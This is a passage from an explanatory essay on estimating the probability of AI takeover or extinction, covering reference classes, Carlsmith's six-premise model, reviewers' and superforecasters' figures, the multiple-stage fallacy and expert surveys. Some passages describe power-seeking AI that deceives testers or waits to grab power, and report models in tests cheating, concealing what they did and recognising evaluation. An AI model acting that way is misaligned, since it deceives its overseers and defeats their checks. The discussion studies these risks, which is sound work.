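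It is also unclear which contacts to count. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the economist Robin Hanson called past contacts between societies the obvious outside view of a future meeting with aliens. Yudkowsky replied that someone else could extrapolate from contacts that became more peaceful as technology advanced and conclude that very advanced aliens would be extremely peaceful. He thinks people in such cases choose the reference class to suit a conclusion they already hold.

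### Technologies that people feared

People feared many technologies before AI, and none has wiped out humanity, so the base rate from those cases is zero. But a forecaster can't use zero as the probability, because a short run of luck would produce the same record.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this. If s of the n cases so far ended in disaster, the chance that the next one does is

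P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

To see where it comes from, suppose that before looking at the record you think every possible disaster rate p, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. With a rate of p, the chance of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. If you weight each possible rate by how well it predicts the harmless record, and take the average, you get

P = ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

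where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule with s = 0.

Suppose a forecaster lists 20 technologies that people once feared could end the world, none of which caused a disaster. Laplace's rule of succession then gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. Another forecaster treats AI as one more major invention and lists 1,000 of those, also with no disasters, so she gets 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The two agree on the historical facts, but their estimates differ by a factor of 45 because she counted more harmless inventions. Neither estimate covers a set period, since the rule gives the chance that the next invention causes a disaster, not the chance of a disaster in the next year or decade.

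Freitas-Groff's version differs only slightly. From a timeline of historic inventions, he picked those that he could imagine leading to something like extinction. His starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After n cases without a disaster, it puts the chance of one at 1/(2 + 2n). When he grouped the inventions into about ten categories, the estimate was 4.5%, the same as Laplace's rule gives for 20 cases. When he counted the inventions individually, of which there seem to have been about 90, the estimate fell to 0.5%. Laplace's rule would give 8.3% for his ten categories, so the starting assumption changes the estimate by a factor of about two here, while the way of counting changes it by a factor of about nine.

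Ten harmless categories are also consistent with a high risk. If the true chance of extinction were 37% for each category, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving all ten. Freitas-Groff nevertheless thinks the 4.5% should be treated as roughly an upper limit, because the calculation starts by assuming a 50% chance that the first threatening invention kills everyone and leaves out all other evidence, including how long humanity has survived.

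One problem with this class is that some of its trials aren't over. A list of feared technologies would presumably include nuclear weapons, which could still cause a catastrophe, so it is too early to count them as harmless. Another problem is that earlier inventions had no goals. Somebody had to fire the missile or release the germ, and Freitas-Groff notes that it is difficult to kill everyone by accident. An AI trying to kill everyone could look for survivors. He makes the same point about asteroids and other known threats, whose estimated risks are the lowest in his collection.

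### Prophecies that failed

A sceptic can take the base rate from past predictions instead of past technologies. taw, a writer on the LessWrong forum, put belief in the *Singularity*, an explosive growth in machine intelligence, in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%. Hanson has suggested a milder class. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compares worries about AI with older worries about admitting too many immigrants or letting the next generation question its traditions.

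Applying Laplace's rule to a thousand failed prophecies gives the next one about a 0.1% chance of coming true. But this measures how reliable prophets are. If another thousand people had predicted the end of the world in the Middle Ages, the estimate would halve, even though nothing about AI would be different. And as with the record of human survival, nobody would be left to record extinction if it happened, so every list of extinction predictions consists entirely of failures.

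That objection doesn't apply to predictions of takeover or of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, since survivors could record those. For these outcomes, a long list of false alarms is a fair reason to be wary of anyone who predicts the end of the world because it feels imminent. It is weaker evidence against a warning that rests on a testable claim about how a machine will behave, unless the earlier predictions did too.

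### Does anything fit?

All of this is an example of the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and nothing in the event itself determines which class is right. Insurers face the same problem, but they can test their choice of class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that an insurer can start with all the drivers in a city and then narrow the class by age or type of car. There are enough drivers and accidents to check whether the narrower class predicts better. Narrowing "inventions" to "superhuman AI" leaves no cases, and the article concludes that existential risk from AI has no reference class.

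Hanson thinks the outside view is most useful when we know little. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes him arguing that new theories are far too easy to invent, so we should test them on familiar matters before trusting them on remote ones. He prefers categories that a community of researchers has found useful. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), recommends starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for the details of the case. But his evidence comes from the ordinary questions used in forecasting tournaments.

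Hanson's own reference class for AI is a series of jumps in growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The human population doubled every 230,000 years when people were hunters and every 860 years once they farmed. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. In a more recent statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects another jump within the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. But we can't infer from these growth rates who will be in charge.

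Yudkowsky thinks AI is too unlike any of these things for the comparison to be very informative. He accepts that the outside view works for students who plan to finish an essay ten days early and then finish one day early, as they did last time, because each essay is much like the many before it. His test is that the new case should differ from past cases no more than they differ from one another. He thinks superhuman AI clearly fails this test, because it differs from farming and steam engines in ways that matter far more than the differences between those two.

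Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past events to compare AI with "reference class tennis". Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry, and taw with failed prophecies. If Yudkowsky had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that people who expect things to carry on as before will be badly wrong. Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the events he chose. So Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes: what the AI can do, what it is trying to do and what could stop it.

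Yudkowsky has the stronger case on the narrow point, because the experiments on essays and missile launches don't show that four growth rates or a list of prophets can predict what a superintelligence will do. But his alternative doesn't produce a probability either. He recommends a "weak inside view", which draws only loose conclusions about what will eventually happen, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side. Estimating a probability from causes requires a probability for each step, and those come from judgement too. Hanson also objected that he had never tried to use a base rate to end the discussion. He had spent years arguing about the details, and thought Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", needed a better track record before they could support such large conclusions.

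Muehlhauser's example of a success for the inside view is the speed of computer chips. Extrapolating from decades of steady increases would have meant predicting more of the same, but physics gave people reason to expect that heat would stop the rise, and in 2004 it stalled. But a researcher who later checked the industry's forecasts found that although engineers had warned years ahead that speeds might stop rising between 2003 and 2005, nobody he could find had predicted that they would. The official targets stayed far too optimistic until 2007. Even with well-understood physics, people could use the mechanism to see what could go wrong, but not how likely it was.

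### Weighing several classes

As a middle course, Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes, giving more weight to those that seem most relevant, and then adjusting for what is special about the case. He compares this to choosing a restaurant in a strange city from reviews, a friend's advice and your own tastes. If you then eat a berry that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, your forecast of how much you'll enjoy dinner should change, regardless of the reviews. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it.

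This is close to what Freitas-Groff did, and he doesn't think reference class tennis makes the exercise pointless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a given number. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 50% has to think that superhuman AI will be to us roughly what humans were to the mammoths, while someone who puts it below 0.01% has to treat AI as no more dangerous than the average item on a list of asteroids, exploding stars and bioweapons. But the weights are still a matter of judgement, so people who disagree about which classes fit will also disagree about how to weight them.

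To adjust the starting odds, Freitas-Groff suggests asking how strongly an argument favours one answer over the other, and multiplying the odds by that amount. The forecaster who counted 20 feared technologies starts with odds of disaster of 1 to 21, and the one who counted 1,000 inventions starts with 1 to 1,001. Suppose both read an argument about AI's goals and agree that they would be five times as likely to come across such a good argument if AI were going to cause a disaster as if it weren't. Their odds become 5 to 21 and 5 to 1,001, so the first now puts the risk at 19% and the second at 0.5%. To reach even odds, the first would need arguments that favour disaster by 21 to 1, and the second by 1,001 to 1.

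## Can the probability be built up from the steps of an argument?

One way to get a probability from the reasoning about causes that Yudkowsky prefers is to split the path to takeover into steps, estimate the chance of each step *given* that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula holds for any three events. People dispute the estimates that go into it and the routes to disaster it leaves out.

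Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working for Open Philanthropy. He gave each of six premises a probability and arrived at about a 5% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power over people.

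| Premise (by 2070) | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
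| 5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.4% is Carlsmith's chance of an AI takeover by 2070. Neither it nor the 5.1% is a chance of extinction.

The first figure is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. The second is based on his view that planning and awareness of the world are useful for many jobs, and may also appear as a by-product of making AI more sophisticated. He leaves a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised tools will do those jobs instead.

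Carlsmith finds the third premise much harder to think about. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems for how they behave and don't directly control or understand their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. Ordinary testing should also expose many systems that behave badly. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but in 2021 he was unsure how common that would be.

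If dangerous systems look worth using, he thinks the less careful companies and governments will probably use them, and others will feel pressure to keep up. He therefore gives premise 4 a 65% probability. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He expects smaller incidents to come first and give people a chance to react.

Damage on the scale of six hurricanes is still far from the end of human control. People have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power. Carlsmith still gives premise 5 a 40% probability because a world that had already let AI do so much damage would probably be responding badly. Safer systems might cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Some systems might also behave well for years after release, until an open grab for power was worth the risk. The last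 premise is mostly a question of values, and somebody who expected the AIs to create a good future would give it a lower probability.

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also has doubts about the picture as a whole, because it feels to him like "a very specific way things could go" and because the people he discusses it with most are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

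### Why he doubled the total

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. He explained why a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. His earlier estimates of a 65% chance of APS systems and a 5% chance of catastrophe implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe *given* APS systems. In effect, he had predicted that if he one day faced machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

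Carlsmith compares this with the rule that, to be consistent, you should never give more than a 1 in x chance to your probability later rising x-fold. Suppose you put takeover at 5% but think there is a 60% chance that new evidence will move you to 10%. Those cases alone contribute 6% (0.6 × 10%), so your 5% was too low. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled soon after he published it, which by this rule he should have thought less than 50% likely. He writes that he may have received worrying evidence in the meantime, or perhaps "I was just wrong".

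Carlsmith's correction rests on an imagined feeling, which is an odd basis for a forecast. He accepts that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of a crash just because she knows she'll panic on the plane. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then, but he calls this a judgement call. He also raised the total directly, without giving new figures for his six premises, so readers can't tell which of them he would now change.

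In his latest statement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he puts a "double-digit" probability on AI technology "destroying the entire future of the human species". This is consistent with his 2022 revision, but he gives no end date and doesn't break the probability into steps.

### Same steps, very different answers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own estimates for the premises, and twelve of the reviews are public. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their final medians, from May 2023. The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's original figures and those of the eight named reviewers who put a number on every premise. The reviewers include philosophers,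 forecasters and AI researchers.

| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Takeover | 6. Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
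| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went higher still. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he calls 5% "much too low". He used only three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, and ended above 77%, almost four million times Thorstad's figure. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was closer to Carlsmith. He put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

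Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two premises account for most of the gap. His probability is 400 times lower on premise 3 and 80 times lower on premise 5, which together make a factor of 32,000. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. Carlsmith reports in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that Thorstad has since called even his own figure "too generous". Thorstad also isn't convinced that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound.

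However, two people's final probabilities can be far apart even without extreme numbers. Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's figures never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but Kokotajlo's are higher on all six, so the products differ by a factor of more than 100.

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with his 14%. They disagree with him much more about whether such a disaster would grow into a takeover, which he puts at 40% and they put at 5%.

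Reviewers disagree about that step. Aschenbrenner expected people to regain control fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems deceived them together for a long time. He expected many competing systems, better computer security, control over the supply of computing power, and other AIs to help. Soares thinks only an AI within a narrow range of ability could do enormous damage and still be stopped. He thinks the world may therefore never get a useful warning, and would not make good use of one if it did.

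Carlsmith's total depends heavily on premises 4 and 5. If his figures for the other four premises stay fixed, using the superforecasters' 25% and 5% for these two lowers the total from 5% to 0.25%, while using Kokotajlo's 90% and 95% raises it to 17%. People who agree on the other four premises can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly 70.

Carlsmith became a little less confident in his own view after seeing the superforecasters' results. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also thinks premise 6, which they put at 40%, is more a matter of ethics than of forecasting. That objection is fair, but it affects only the final step. Even without premise 6, their figures imply about a 0.5% chance of takeover, a tenth of his.

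### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers suspected that the method itself pushes the estimate down. The alleged mistake, called the *multiple stage fallacy*, is to list the stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a small number. You can make almost any claim look unlikely this way if you look for enough stages.

The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 list of six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the chance of passing all six is 1.6%. By the following spring Trump had passed four, which on the same reasoning left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver had probably estimated each stage from his original picture of the race. Yudkowsky thinks Silver should have imagined a world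 in which Trump had already won four times, and asked what he would then believe about Trump. He allows that a low forecast at the start may still have been reasonable.

Estimating each step without updating on the earlier ones can make the final probability much too low. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control and a 50% chance that it is easy. Disaster takes three steps, each with a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, which is 36.5%, about three times higher. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance and, if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

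The number of steps can have a similar effect. Many people are reluctant to go above 90% on anything uncertain. Someone who gives 90% to each of five steps gets a product of 59%, but if she splits the same argument into twenty steps and still gives each 90%, she gets 12%.

The product also leaves out every route that skips a step. For example, Carlsmith says somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system too limited to count as APS might still seek power. He therefore treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

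Soares and Lifland also object to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for disaster to happen, but you could just as well list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. The author's choice of list can reverse the conclusion, even with the same cautious-looking probabilities. With six conditions at 80% each, the chance of disaster is 26% if disaster requires all six, and 74% if survival does.

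Listing many separate routes to disaster can lead to the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the total will be too high if each route is given slightly too much probability. Ten independent routes at 2% each give an 18% chance that at least one leads to disaster. At 10% each, which still sounds modest, they give 65%.

Estimating the probability without splitting the argument is no safer, because a vivid story about an AI that escapes, copies itself and seizes power can feel like one event when it depends on a dozen. Carlsmith replies in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he also reduced his six premises to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weak reassurance, as he partly admits, because he already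 knew the six-premise result.

Better evidence comes from people whose overall estimate differs from the product of their estimates for each premise. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters directly about the fallacy. Their medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall median was 1%, five times as high. Some of this gap may come from multiplying medians, since the middle answer on each premise can belong to a different person. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. If these gaps are typical, multiplying the premises may understate people's real beliefs by a factor of up to about five. That could be the difference between 2% and 10%, but it explains hardly any of the gap between Thorstad's and Soares's estimates.

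### What has changed since 2021

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims that are easier to check. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Evidence on claims like this has grown quickly, but most of it concerns the first three premises.

AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and are spending heavily to build better ones. The first two premises therefore look much stronger than they did in 2021. They aren't quite certain, because Carlsmith's definition also requires a system to understand how having power over people would affect its plans. If we set both to 100% and keep his other figures, the overall probability rises from 5% to 10%.

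Premise 3 has probably become more likely too. In tests, models have cheated, concealed what they had done and recognised that they were being tested, which makes ordinary testing a less reliable safeguard than Carlsmith hoped. But cheating on a programming task is very different from seeking power over humanity. Testers also caught these models, which is some evidence that developers can find the problem before it does serious harm, though we can infer little from it about the systems they failed to catch.

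We still have almost no evidence about the premises that divide people most. No AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, so nobody has seen how governments and companies would respond or whether they could regain control. Even if we accept the first three premises as certain, Carlsmith's figures for the last three give a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' give 0.5%.

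## What do surveys of AI experts report, and how much depends on the wording?

Only a few dozen people have published probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Surveys reach many more people, but respondents usually give one overall probability without the reasoning behind it.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its methods *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". The newest results it had published by then came from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%.

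The survey by Grace and colleagues was the largest of AI researchers up to then. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. In a pilot, researchers who were offered $50 replied more often than those offered nothing, so Grace and colleagues offered everyone $50. They got replies from 15% of the people they contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in 2025 that was 53% larger, but only 4% of the people they contacted replied.

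### Four questions about disaster

Every researcher got a question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, followed later by one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
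| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

All of these questions cover more than extinction. "Permanent and severe disempowerment" would include an AI takeover that left everyone alive, and perhaps a human dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability is for extinction, and that the share may be low. Some researchers wrote in about other disasters. News stories that report a 5% chance of extinction therefore describe a narrower outcome than the question does.

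The second row shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could wipe people out. But its median is twice as high and its mean is 3.2 points higher. The gap in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The second question probably drew higher estimates because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

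Adding a 100-year limit made little difference. Either the researchers think the danger will come within a century if at all, or they paid little attention to the limit.

Researchers answering the last question had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their mean probability of disaster was only 9%, although this assumption ought to raise it. One possible reason is that they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so every point they gave to disaster had to come from another outcome.

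Wording also changed the forecasts of AI progress. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. Those asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task said in 17 years. Others were asked how likely this was within set numbers of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Grace and colleagues take these effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide to the future.

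### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, at 5%. The mean is 16.3%, almost exactly the mean of the 1,321 real answers, and the two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of it. If the highest answer were 40% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 12.3% and the median would stay the same.

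The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean combines the estimates into a single probability that weights every researcher equally, but a minority with high estimates largely determines it. Neither figure is a consensus, since the middle half of the researchers' answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points.

The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though researchers in 2023 expected machines that can do every task to arrive 13 years earlier than they had in 2022. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but researchers wouldn't necessarily give higher risk figures today.

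Other surveys of researchers differ, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare several in the 2025 journal version of their paper. In a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two of the same conferences, the median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 natural language processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone could agree that such a catastrophe is plausible while putting the chance at 1%.

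### Did worried researchers reply more often?

About 85% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that this didn't produce the 5%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so very few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

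That last result counters the charge of bias, but it weakens the case for treating the figure as expert judgement. The lowest category was for people who couldn't remember ever having thought about the question. They know how to build AI systems, but they may not have thought about whether governments could regain control of one, which is the point on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree.

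Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. A survey taken at one time can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who are already worried are more likely to learn them.

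Some of the differences in response rates push the estimate down. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

### Asking people who already worry

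In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

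The question didn't mention AI, so these figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

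The median is probably high mainly because of who attended, though. People rarely give their careers to preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. Other safety researchers complained that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle, which doesn't include everyone who worries about AI, let alone those who don't. The survey is a useful record of what leaders in this field believe, but it isn't an independent check on whether they are right.

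The effect of who is surveyed is clearer when the outcome stays nearly the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave over a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. That is roughly double the share among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, of whom 38% gave at least a 10% chance.

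A survey at a Harvard lecture is a more extreme case. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who had given the highest of the estimates based on Carlsmith's premises, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 audience members. The survey adapted the first question put to the researchers, adding an instruction to assume that AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% afterwards.

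People who choose to attend a talk with that title are not a representative sample of the public. The added assumption and the list of answers may also have raised the figures. People chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5% when calculating the mean. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million would therefore have been counted as putting it at 2.5%.

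The event lasted about an hour. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the newcomers' estimates were clearly easy to move, at least when the main speaker was arguing for a high one.

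Kestin and Soares also point out that AI careers can select for people who think the danger is low, since someone who believed that AI would probably kill everyone might not want to help build it. This could lower the researchers' 5%, just as selection into safety careers raises the summit's 25%.

### When a catastrophe starts at $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what look like much more alarming results. The team, led from the University of Queensland and MIT, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

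"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about 1 in 8,000 of the people alive, and the threshold in the main forecasting studies is over 800 times higher. The financial threshold is lower still, at less than the losses from Hurricane Katrina. An expert could give a high answer because they expect a very expensive cyberattack in the next five years, even if they consider an AI takeover absurd.

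The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, designing weapons or copying themselves. This category includes people deliberately using those capabilities. Misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, is a closer match to takeover. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 9% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, they still put environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%, though few people would consider either a likely route to AI takeover.

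Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasts from tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, where the probabilities for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. They give their own more lenient definition as a reason for the difference. The definition must explain much of the difference, but we can't say exactly how much because different people took part.

These percentages are also means. The Delphi study's 21.5% therefore differs from the 5% in the 2023 survey of researchers, which is a median, in the type of average as well as the outcome. The mean in that survey was three times the median. The Delphi experts also estimated likelihood only for risks in their own fields, and people who choose to specialise in a risk probably take it more seriously than most people do.

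The chances of the 24 risks shouldn't be added together, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon fits two of them) and one disaster could set off others. If 18 risks were independent and had a 10% chance each, there would be an 85% chance that at least one led to catastrophe, but these risks aren't independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance that at least one happens, and they warn against inferring from their results that it is high.

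| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| 89 people before a book talk, 2026 | As for the researchers, if companies go largely unimpeded | No limit | About 50% | 50.5% |
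| Specialists among 272 experts, 2025 | AI misalignment causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | By late 2030 | – | About 17% |

### Percentages or odds

All these people answered in percentages. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether that affects the answers. Alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), it surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

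In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to estimate each risk as "1 in X". It first showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning at some point in your life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
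| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Other accounts of the experiment give either 1 in 15 million, which is the estimate for extinction from any cause, or 1 in 30 million, which is the estimate for extinction from AI alone.

This is probably because most people start with a feeling, such as "very unlikely, but not impossible", rather than a number, and then choose an answer that seems to fit the scale they are given. We mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so 5% sounds small, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 sounds enormous next to the odds of being struck by lightning.

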